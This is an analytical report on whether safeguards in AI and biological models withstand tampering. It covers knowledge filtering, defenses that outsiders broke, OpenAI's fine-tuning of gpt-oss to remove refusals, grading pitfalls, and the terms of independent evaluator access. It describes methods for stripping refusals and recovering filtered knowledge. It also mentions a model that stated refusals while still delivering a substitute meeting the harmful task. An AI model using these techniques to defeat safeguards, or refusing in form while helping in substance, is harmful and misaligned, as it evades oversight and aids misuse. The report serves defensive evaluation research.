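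Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a weaker effect in the same model. They fine-tuned it on 110 genomes of viruses that infect people. On 12 held-out genomes, it did slightly better than a version trained on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also became better than chance at recognizing mutations that help an unseen virus evade antibodies, scoring 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a specialized tool scored 0.8.

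Neither group had a version of Evo 2 trained without the filter, so they couldn't measure how much ability the filter had removed or how much of it fine-tuning restored. Maiwald and colleagues could, because they trained their own protein models with and without viral data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and had little effect on other proteins.

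They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The computing cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and $47 to $79 for the largest model. Because the cost rose with model size, it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. These figures leave out the cost of finding the data, which is low for proteins because most sequences are public. The obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues expected from scarce training text is therefore mostly absent here.

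Some of these researchers and most of the *Deep Ignorance* team worked at the AI Security Institute, which described filtering in protein models as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each size and filter, and they measured prediction of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code as a precaution, so outsiders can't rescale their models and repeat the attack as Rosati and colleagues did with *Deep Ignorance*.

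### DETER

Filtering misses some documents that teach part of the unwanted subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore uses some of the removed documents to train the model against that subject. After every 50 training steps on filtered text, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on these documents. Glarou and Jaggi tested the method in November 2026 on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

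They measured how much medical text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, an attacker had to fine-tune a model on before it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They chose the learning rate and schedule that worked best against each model. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. Token filtering removes medical words and phrases instead of whole documents.

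| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, attackers needed 2.09 million tokens of text to overcome DETER, about 20 times as much as for document filtering and 9 times as much as for token filtering. But that is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that this is small in absolute terms and that the attacks overcame every method. On medical test questions, DETER lost its lead over token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

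DETER's advantage grew with model size, but this trend is based on one pretraining run per size, and the largest model used a weaker suppression setting than the others. A model's score before an attack can also mislead. One variant seemed to suppress medical knowledge far more strongly, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

Document filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to 300 million, about 3,000 times as many. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery, so neither figure measures how durable filtering is in general. Glarou and Jaggi have published their code, so outsiders could test DETER with rescaled weights or with fine-tuning on questions instead of PubMed text.

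## What the count of broken defenses can show

Outsiders have broken most of the defenses in their published re-tests. The share they broke depends on which defenses they chose and what they counted as a break, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the next defense will fail.

### The batch results together

The table lists studies that each tested several defenses. Tramèr et al. and Nasr et al. did not sort their breaks into complete and partial ones, so the classification in those two rows comes from applying a 90% cutoff to their published figures.

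| Study | Choice of targets | Tested | Result | What counted as a complete break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Every detector in the first seven papers on the approach | 10 detectors | 9 complete, 1 partial | The informed attacker evaded the detector with small image changes |
| Athalye and colleagues | All papers at one conference that claimed robustness to an informed attacker without a proof | 9 defenses | 6 complete, 1 partial, 2 held | Accuracy fell below 10% |
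| Tramèr and colleagues | One defense per idea, from three conferences | 13 defenses | 10 complete, 3 partial | The attack worked on at least 90% of inputs |
| Croce and Hein | Recent conference papers with a model or code available | 58 results | 57 lower than reported, 20 of them by more than 10 points | No cutoff; the study compared scores |
| Nasr and colleagues | Well-known defenses of four kinds | 12 defenses | 11 complete, 1 partial | Attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time on some model |
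| Che and colleagues, 2025 | Unlearning methods on one model | 8 methods | 7 complete, 1 partial | Tampering raised the WMDP biology score above 55% (original model: 70%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Defended models that the designers had released | 5 models | All 5 | Harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1, with little loss of ability |
| Zloczower and colleagues, 2026 | Six defenses on four models | 72 runs | All 72 | Any rise in harmfulness |

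The share of defenses counted as broken can range from nearly all to very few, depending on the definition of a break. AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein built, gave a lower score than the authors had reported in 57 of 58 cases. But of the 46 models without a random component in Croce and Hein's main results, it pushed only four below 10% accuracy, a break rate of 9% by the cutoff in the row for Athalye and colleagues.

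The rate is low partly because nobody tailored AutoAttack to the individual defenses. The samples also differ. Many of Croce and Hein's models used adversarial training, the approach that has held up best, while none of the thirteen defenses in Tramèr and colleagues' study relied on it alone.

### How attackers choose their targets

Tramèr and colleagues settled on their thirteen defenses before attacking them and published every result, so they did not quietly drop any that held. They could still have chosen weak ones. They picked k-Winners-Take-All because it deliberately hides the gradient, which earlier work had called a fundamental flaw. They also suspected from the start that a defense based on compressing images would fall easily, since its paper contained no adaptive test. But they included one defense because it strengthened an earlier one and looked like a strong candidate, and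 they expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive their attacks.

Their rule of taking one defense per idea also affects the count. Carlini and colleagues, who used a similar rule for their benchmark of AI attackers, note that dozens of published defenses are variants of adversarial training that hardly differ to an attacker. If a field had 60 papers on variants of one idea that withstands attack, and 13 papers each on a different idea that fails, a study that took one defense per idea would break 13 of 14, or 93%. Yet only 13 of the 73 papers (18%) would describe a defense that fails.

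Publication also biases the count. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so each published attack paper tends to report breaking eight or more. Failed attacks are even harder to publish. If a team attacked twenty defenses, broke ten and wrote up only those ten, readers would see only successful attacks, even though half the defenses had held. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by reporting the two defenses they could not break.

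The known breaks also cover a small part of the literature. By March 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted just over thirty peer-reviewed image defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. Their search had found 1,652 papers that might propose an image defense. The search deliberately allowed false positives, so the real total is lower. Even so, most of these defenses have probably never faced a published outside attack, and nobody knows how many would withstand one.

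### Turning counts into failure rates

Suppose researchers have published 100 defenses, and attackers choose 13 and break them all. The true failure rate for the 100 could be anywhere from 13%, if the other 87 would hold, to 100%, if they would all fail. We can't narrow that range without knowing how the attackers chose.

A random choice would narrow it a great deal. For k breaks in n random tests, Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

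(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

The table applies it to several counts, as if each were a random sample.

| Count | Share broken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen of thirteen (Tramèr and colleagues) | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| Seven of nine (Athalye and colleagues, all breaks) | 78% | 45% to 94% |
| Six of nine (the same study, complete breaks only) | 67% | 35% to 88% |
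| Five of eight (the same, without the method its authors did not intend as a defense) | 63% | 31% to 86% |
| Two of two (RepNoise and TAR) | 100% | 34% to 100% |

The count by Athalye and colleagues is the most useful of these because it covers every paper of one kind at one conference. The failure rate for those nine papers was 78%, with no sampling error. The interval matters only if the nine are treated as a sample of similar papers elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers who can't see inside the model. If those three would have withstood attack, the failure rate among all twelve would be 58%.

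The interval is wide, but it is probably still too narrow. Wilson's formula assumes that each defense fails or holds independently of the others. All seven broken defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, so they were closer to repeated examples of one mistake than to seven independent failures.

### Why these rates don't carry over to tamper resistance

An image defense has to withstand tiny changes to a picture, and a complete break leaves the model with almost no accuracy. Tamper resistance has no equally clear point at which a defense counts as broken. Enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard on an open-weight model, so a count that ignored the attacker's budget would include every tamper-resistance defense.

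A meaningful count would include only claims that state an attack budget and show how many failed within it. Qi and colleagues tested two such claims, for RepNoise and the first version of TAR, and both failed. They did not choose the two at random, and even if they had, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 34%.

The larger studies of open-weight models are more relevant to tamper resistance than the image studies, but some of the defenses they tested were built for weaker attackers. A new method's resemblance to an old one is also a poor predictor of whether it will hold up. TAR borrowed its basic idea from adversarial training, the most durable image defense, and its first claim still failed. The record of broken defenses is a good reason to expect a new tamper-resistance claim to weaken when outsiders test it, but it doesn't supply a percentage.

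### Why authors get better results than outsiders

One explanation is that authors gain little from a thorough test. Carlini (2020) points out in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Authors also have limited time, and nobody requires them to spend it on strong attacks. Carlini doesn't believe that they set out to run bad tests.

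Reviewers can make the problem worse even if most authors test well. Imagine 100 submitted defenses that all have a true robust accuracy of 40%. Ninety teams measure it correctly, and ten mistakenly report 60%. If reviewers accept only results above 50%, they accept only the ten wrong papers. Carlini describes this kind of pressure, with reviewers rejecting careful papers that make limited claims. Three leading conferences were each receiving 50 to 100 defense papers at the time, and there were too few qualified reviewers to check them.

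A weak test can make a defense look better than one that was tested carefully, as happened with two of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues re-tested in 2018. The designers of one method attacked it properly and reported only 16% accuracy, which the re-test roughly confirmed. Thermometer encoding's designers used a weak attack and reported 80%, even though they allowed pixel changes twice as large.

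Honest coding errors also tend to make defenses look stronger, because a mistake in an attack's code usually weakens the attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected such an error in the original test of a method for detecting doctored speech recordings. Its developers had designed nearly the right attack, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper's description, and it succeeded every time. The developers had not released their attack code, so nobody could confirm the error. Since both teams used almost the same attack, neither a lack of ideas nor the advantage of moving second explains the difference in results well.

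In other cases, the authors lacked experience with attacks. One team combined many networks using error-correcting codes and reported almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half the full brightness range. As with Sabre, accuracy that high was a sign that the attack had failed, but the team presented the graph of these results as crucial evidence that its defense did not mask gradients.

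Experience doesn't reliably prevent researchers from designing defenses that pass their original tests and then fail independent attacks. David Wagner co-wrote both the 2017 study that evaded ten detectors and the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients. Wagner later helped design StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues broke with success rates of 100% and 96%. Chawin Sitawarin, another of StruQ's designers, was a lead author of the study that broke it. Stephen Casper has criticized overstated claims of tamper resistance, and Casper's own defense, LAT, was among the five that failed in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. These researchers may not have run the original tests themselves, and stronger attacks on language models appeared later. Still, given their experience, ignorance alone is unlikely to explain why the original tests missed these weaknesses.

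The effort authors put into testing also matters, although computing time is only part of it. In the one case where AutoAttack did not lower the reported score, the authors had run 200 steps of their attack from 180 starting points. They reported 52.81%, and Croce and Hein got 52.84%. On average, though, authors had used about as much computing as AutoAttack needs and still got scores that were too high, often because they ran the wrong attack.

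Carlini writes that four outside researchers spent two months breaking the thirteen defenses, which is less than five days per defense. A proper attack therefore took these specialists a small fraction of the six months that Carlini imagines an author spending on a defense.

Attackers gain from moving second, but MELON's case suggests that this advantage often accounts for the smaller part of the gap between reported and independent results. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense's design and 95% of the time with it. MELON's developers could have run the uninformed search before publishing if a search that strong had been available to them. Similarly, AutoAttack lowered nearly every reported score without being tailored to the particular defense.

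The evidence fits a simple account in which authors stop testing when the results look good, and reviewers seldom make them continue. Bugs, short runs and badly chosen attacks then go unnoticed because nobody with a reason to find them is looking. This account doesn't require deliberate exaggeration, and the authors' conduct is some evidence against it. Every team in the 2020 study shared its defense code, and twelve of the thirteen acknowledged that the attacks worked.

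A controlled experiment could separate these causes better. Researchers could choose at random whether each new defense is attacked by its own authors or by outsiders, give both groups the same time and computing power, and pay both for every break. If the authors found as many breaks as the outsiders, incentives would be the likely cause of the usual gap. None of the studies in the table made this comparison.

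### Evidence that a defense holds

A failed attack is informative only if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a weak defense. Let w be the chance that a defense is weak before anyone outside tests it, and q the chance that one team finds the flaw in a weak defense. After n teams have tried independently and failed, the chance that the defense is weak is

w(1 − q)ⁿ / (w(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − w).

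Suppose the chance that a defense is weak is 78%, as in the 2018 sample. If each team would find an existing flaw half the time, one failed attack lowers that chance to 64%, and five lower it to 10%. If each team would find the flaw only one time in ten, five failed attacks lower it only to 68%. Teams that all run the same public attack provide little more evidence than one team.

Attackers need skill, time and access. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly which defenses are in place. They also ask authors to release their code, give people an easy way to try the defense, and spend some time attacking it by hand themselves, since designers often know best where a defense is weak.

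A public challenge or a standing bounty could meet these conditions and would also make failed attacks public, which journals and conferences rarely do. For a tamper-resistance claim, the organizers would have to release the defended weights and state the attacker's budget and the score that counts as a break. An unclaimed prize would be weak evidence if no capable team had tried for it, so the organizers should also publish how many people entered and how long they worked. They could include a second model with a weakness they know about but don't disclose. If entrants broke that model but not the defended one, their failure would be much stronger evidence that the defense works.

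In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants collectively beat every scenario, including those where the automated search had failed. A defense that survived a contest of that size would have passed a much harder test than any fixed list of attacks.

Further attacks can also leave a defense's measured accuracy almost unchanged. For Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, re-tests in 2018 and 2020 both came within 3 points of the reported accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues cut the accuracy of one version of asymmetrical adversarial training from 55% to 37%, then checked whether a stronger attack would lower it further. Doubling the number of attack steps and starting the search from ten different points lowered it by only about one more point. Because the defense was also simple and showed no sign of masking gradients, they concluded that 37% was probably close to its real accuracy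 under attack.

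## What outsiders can check when the grading data are private

Qi and colleagues could find the faults in the tests of RepNoise and TAR because they had the models, the attack code, the questions and the answers. A developer that tests for knowledge about weapons may have good reason to withhold most of these, and what outsiders can still check depends on which ones it withholds.

### The parts of a tamper-resistance claim

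A claim that a model withstands tampering depends on the model's weights, the attack's training data and settings, the test questions, the attacked model's answers, and the grader that scored them. The table covers the case where the developer has released the defended weights and kept everything else private.

| Part | What an outsider can do | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
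| Defended weights | Rerun: download the model and attack it | That the developer tested this exact version |
| Attack data and settings | Replace them with another attack | How many settings and random seeds the developer tried |
| Questions | Replace them with a public test such as WMDP | That the private questions measure the hazard, and that nobody chose them after seeing the results |
| Model answers | Generate new ones to public questions | What the attacked model wrote in the original test |
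| Grader | Replace it with another model or with experts | How often the original grader was wrong |

Access to the weights matters most, because an outsider who has them can attack the model without knowing anything about the developer's own attack. Measuring the result is harder. Suppose an outsider's fine-tuning raises the model's WMDP biology score from 25% to 65%. The developer can reply that WMDP only borders on the most dangerous material and that the attacked model would still fail the private questions. An outsider cannot check the second claim without those questions.

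Developers may also withhold the version of the model without the defense. Outsiders then can't tell how much the defense contributed, as was the case with Evo 2.

Before release, when an outside check would be most useful, all five parts are usually private.

### Which known failures would have stayed hidden

Even if TAR's grading data had been private, outsiders would still have discovered that attacks on it succeed with some random seeds and fail with others, because they needed only the released weights and a public test. They could not have learned how many times the developer had run its private test.

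An outsider could have detected only part of the problem with the misleading prompt format. They could have asked TAR's first model public questions with and without the chat markers and found that it scored higher in one format. That would have cast doubt on a low private score. But without knowing which format the developer had used, they could not have concluded that the private score was wrong.

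An outsider without the answers can't check whether the grader was fooled. Hofer and colleagues caught their grader's mistakes because AgentDojo's program code also scored the same attempts, which gave them something to compare. Their grader made attacks look more successful than they were. The opposite mistake, scoring an answer useful to the attacker as a refusal or an error, makes a defense look stronger than it is.

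SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI, tested unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On some tasks the model declined to help and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still scored points. A grader that only looked for refusals would have counted all those runs as safe.

Developers could let readers correct for grading errors, without showing them any answers, by publishing the share s of correct answers that the grader marks as correct and the share f of other answers that it wrongly marks as correct. If t is the true share of questions that the attacked model answers correctly, the reported score is m = s·t + f·(1 − t), so t = (m − f)/(s − f).

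If a reported score is 20% and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, the true score depends on the share of good answers the grader recognizes. It is about 17% if the grader recognizes 95% of them, and 33% if it recognizes only half. Overall accuracy alone would not be enough to work this out, since Hofer and colleagues' grader had high overall accuracy and still badly miscounted successes.

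### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers assumed that an attacker could remove the model's safeguards, rather than claiming that it resists tampering, and asked how capable the altered model would be. Outsiders face the same problem in checking the answer, because it concerns a tampered model and depends heavily on private tests.

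The imagined attacker had expert skills and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but could not build such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

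OpenAI ran four biology tests itself. It built two with the firm Gryphon Scientific, and a third from laboratory protocols that experts wrote for it and that are not online. The fourth, ProtocolQA, is a public set of questions about errors in protocols, which OpenAI changed to require short written answers. GPT-4o graded those answers, and a language model with a rubric graded one of the Gryphon tests. SecureBio supplied four more tests. The hacking challenges came from public competitions.

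On the Gryphon test with the rubric, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. The refusals completely failed to withstand tampering, and the paper reports this openly.

The conclusion about danger rests on a comparison with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. It did worse than o3 on the hacking challenges, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

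Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The strength of the attack and the use of SecureBio's questions make this better evidence than an ordinary self-graded test. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But other choices could have made the model look safer than it is. The paper describes one main fine-tuning run for biology, and its confidence intervals come from resampling the test results, so they don't show how much a second run's results might have differed.

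OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology data sets. The attack also left out the obvious step of training on the removed documents, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge might have raised the scores further. They offer some evidence that the gain would be small, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the halving. Comparing two different models is indirect evidence, and a direct test was possible.

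Outsiders can now attack gpt-oss, but they can't repeat OpenAI's experiment because the company tested a near-final version of the model, kept the fine-tuned weights private and described the training only in outline. They also can't use the WMDP benchmark to check the published scores, because OpenAI's researchers had trained the attacked model on the benchmark's biology and chemistry questions.

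### What METR reviewed

In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the method. OpenAI had shown METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial of the same attack on o4-mini. METR's staff questioned the researchers and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, but the table in METR's review adds up to eight.

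Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model's score on it might therefore decide whether OpenAI classified the model as High. METR's request for more checks led OpenAI to correct an earlier version of the test that overstated models' performance, and to test every model again. METR also asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI strengthened the attack by adding protocols with deliberate errors.

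OpenAI only partly met METR's urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It first said that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can check that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3 in the published results, but not how far either model was from the thresholds.

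OpenAI kept METR's review narrow. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise, whether the justifications for the thresholds were sound, or what an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker might do. METR's example of such an actor is a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

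METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

Someone who reviews a method, rather than attacking the model, can notice that the plan lacks a suitable data set or a fair comparison, as METR did. Without running the code, though, they are unlikely to find a bug or a seed that works better. TAR's designers mistakenly believed that their program varied the order of the training data, and anyone reading their plan would have believed it too.

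METR's review doesn't describe any fine-tuning of gpt-oss by METR. SecureBio's questions tested the model that OpenAI had already attacked. This partly checks OpenAI's questions and grading, but it can't show whether a better attack would have produced a more dangerous model.

### The case for secrecy

The companies that build the most capable models have set out their reasons for withholding such material in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). A detailed account of what a model can do, and of how testers got it to do so, may help someone cause harm or simply draw attention to the possibility. The forum, their industry body, therefore sorts information into three tiers:

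- The public may see the research question, the general method, the main findings, the study's limits and a sample question with hazardous details removed.
- Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers may also see full threat models, detailed methods and some account of how testers raised the model's abilities.
- Only those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and relevant government agencies, should see specific vulnerabilities, training data and private question sets, with some exceptions.

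Keeping the questions private also protects the test. Public questions can end up in training data, as WMDP's did in the gpt-oss study, and the scores then no longer measure how well the model answers unfamiliar questions.

The forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Many tamper-resistance claims are of this kind. If such a claim is true, the attacked model's answers should be of little use to anyone planning harm, so there is less reason to keep them private. The questions and reference answers in the rubric may still be hazardous.

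Under the forum's guidelines, the tiers also let a developer publish less when a test finds a dangerous ability. This is sensible for each test separately, but readers will see more detail from the reassuring tests than from the worrying ones.

The three failures discussed above involve no dangerous biology. A developer can publish the number of fine-tuning runs, the prompt format and the grader's error rates without revealing any questions or answers, so the risk of helping someone build a weapon doesn't justify omitting these details.

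### Reporting standards and outside graders

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025). Developers would state how many questions they used, which version of the model they tested, how they drew out its abilities, and whether they had checked any automatic grader against people or another grader. They would also state in advance what result would prove their conclusion wrong, or admit that they had not done so.

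When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Several of the standard's designers work at METR and SecureBio, which do this sort of assessment.

By these criteria, the gpt-oss paper does well on expert comparisons and statistical uncertainty. But it gives no error rates for its automatic graders and doesn't state what score would have counted as High. Applying STREAM would have exposed both gaps. It might not expose a result that depended on a lucky random seed, because it requires the number of evaluation runs, and a developer could test one fine-tuned model ten times and report ten runs. A version for tampering would also need to require the number of separate attacks. STREAM also covers only how well developers report their tests, so a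 weak attack that was reported well could fully meet the standard.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, created the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* cites the standard's rule that evaluators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and applies it to its own assessments. It decides how to run its tests, discloses any funding from the developer and never lets payment depend on the result. Developers see its reports early and may flag confidential business information for removal, but they may not have a result removed because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

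SecureBio also keeps a private set of questions and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other questions. A model that does much better on the other questions may have been trained on them. For a tamper-resistance claim, the opposite result would be suspicious, because a model whose defense was tuned to suppress answers to known questions would score lower on those than on the private ones. A fault that affects both sets equally, such as a bad prompt format, would not show up in this comparison.

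SecureBio used these practices to evaluate GPT-5.5, a closed model. It had access for about a week, with the outer biological content filter switched off, and published its own results. SecureBio independently graded what the model knows but did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so readers could learn little from the results about how well those safeguards would hold.

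A second group of graders could check a private score more directly by grading a random sample of answers without knowing the first grader's verdicts or which answers came from the defended model. The most useful sample would come from the answers marked harmless, because mistakes there make the defense look stronger than it is. If experts read 59 of these answers and found no grading errors, the first grader's error rate on them would probably be below 5%, by the same arithmetic as for 59 failed attacks.

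Neither the gpt-oss paper nor METR's review describes blind grading of this kind. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a research organization, compared an automatic grader with human experts in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. Their preliminary results suggested that the grader scored answers about laboratory methods as well as the experts did, but the researchers called for a more rigorous study. A grader that matches experts on ordinary models might not do so on a tampered model, which may write in odd ways.

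A developer could also commit to its questions before testing by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the question file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Including a long random string in the file makes it impractical to work out the questions from the hash or check guesses against it. A trusted reviewer who later receives the file can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The developer should commit to the rubric and the pass mark in the same way, since changing either can turn a failure into a success.

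The gpt-oss study included no such public commitment. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds come closest, but outsiders cannot confirm when the company set them. METR suggests that developers at least share concrete thresholds with outside reviewers before testing. Developers would still need to be able to make corrections, as the faulty version of ProtocolQA shows, but they would have to disclose and explain them.

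### Access terms in late 2026

Developers have recently begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

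A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their agreements have different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further conditions from Apollo's agreement.

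| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
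| Other terms for publishing | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings appear. A delay protects users if the company can fix the fault in the meantime, but it would help less with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

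NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, though it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

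The new terms still give assessors more freedom than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Under the November terms, Transluce has editorial control subject to the limits in the table, and it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo and Transluce may say publicly when redactions have affected their conclusions. Readers of a redacted report still can't check the missing evidence, but they know it is missing and don't have to rely only on the developer.

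Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Transluce will examine tests for behavior such as deception, Apollo will look for models' attempts to subvert oversight, METR will study a large training run, and Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings. None of the four is about whether open-weight models resist tampering. Anthropic's agreement covers its own models and safety practices. It keeps Claude's weights private, so outsiders could tamper with them only after a theft or leak.

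An assessor of an open-weight model would not need such deep access, because anyone can attack the model. Outside researchers still need someone to grade the attacked model on private questions. SecureBio ran its questions on the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned, and a similar organization could do the same for versions that independent researchers had attacked, returning only an overall score. It would have to vet the researchers and limit how often they could submit, since a malicious one could use the scores to improve a dangerous model. Outsiders could then test a developer's claim on questions that neither they nor the developer had seen.
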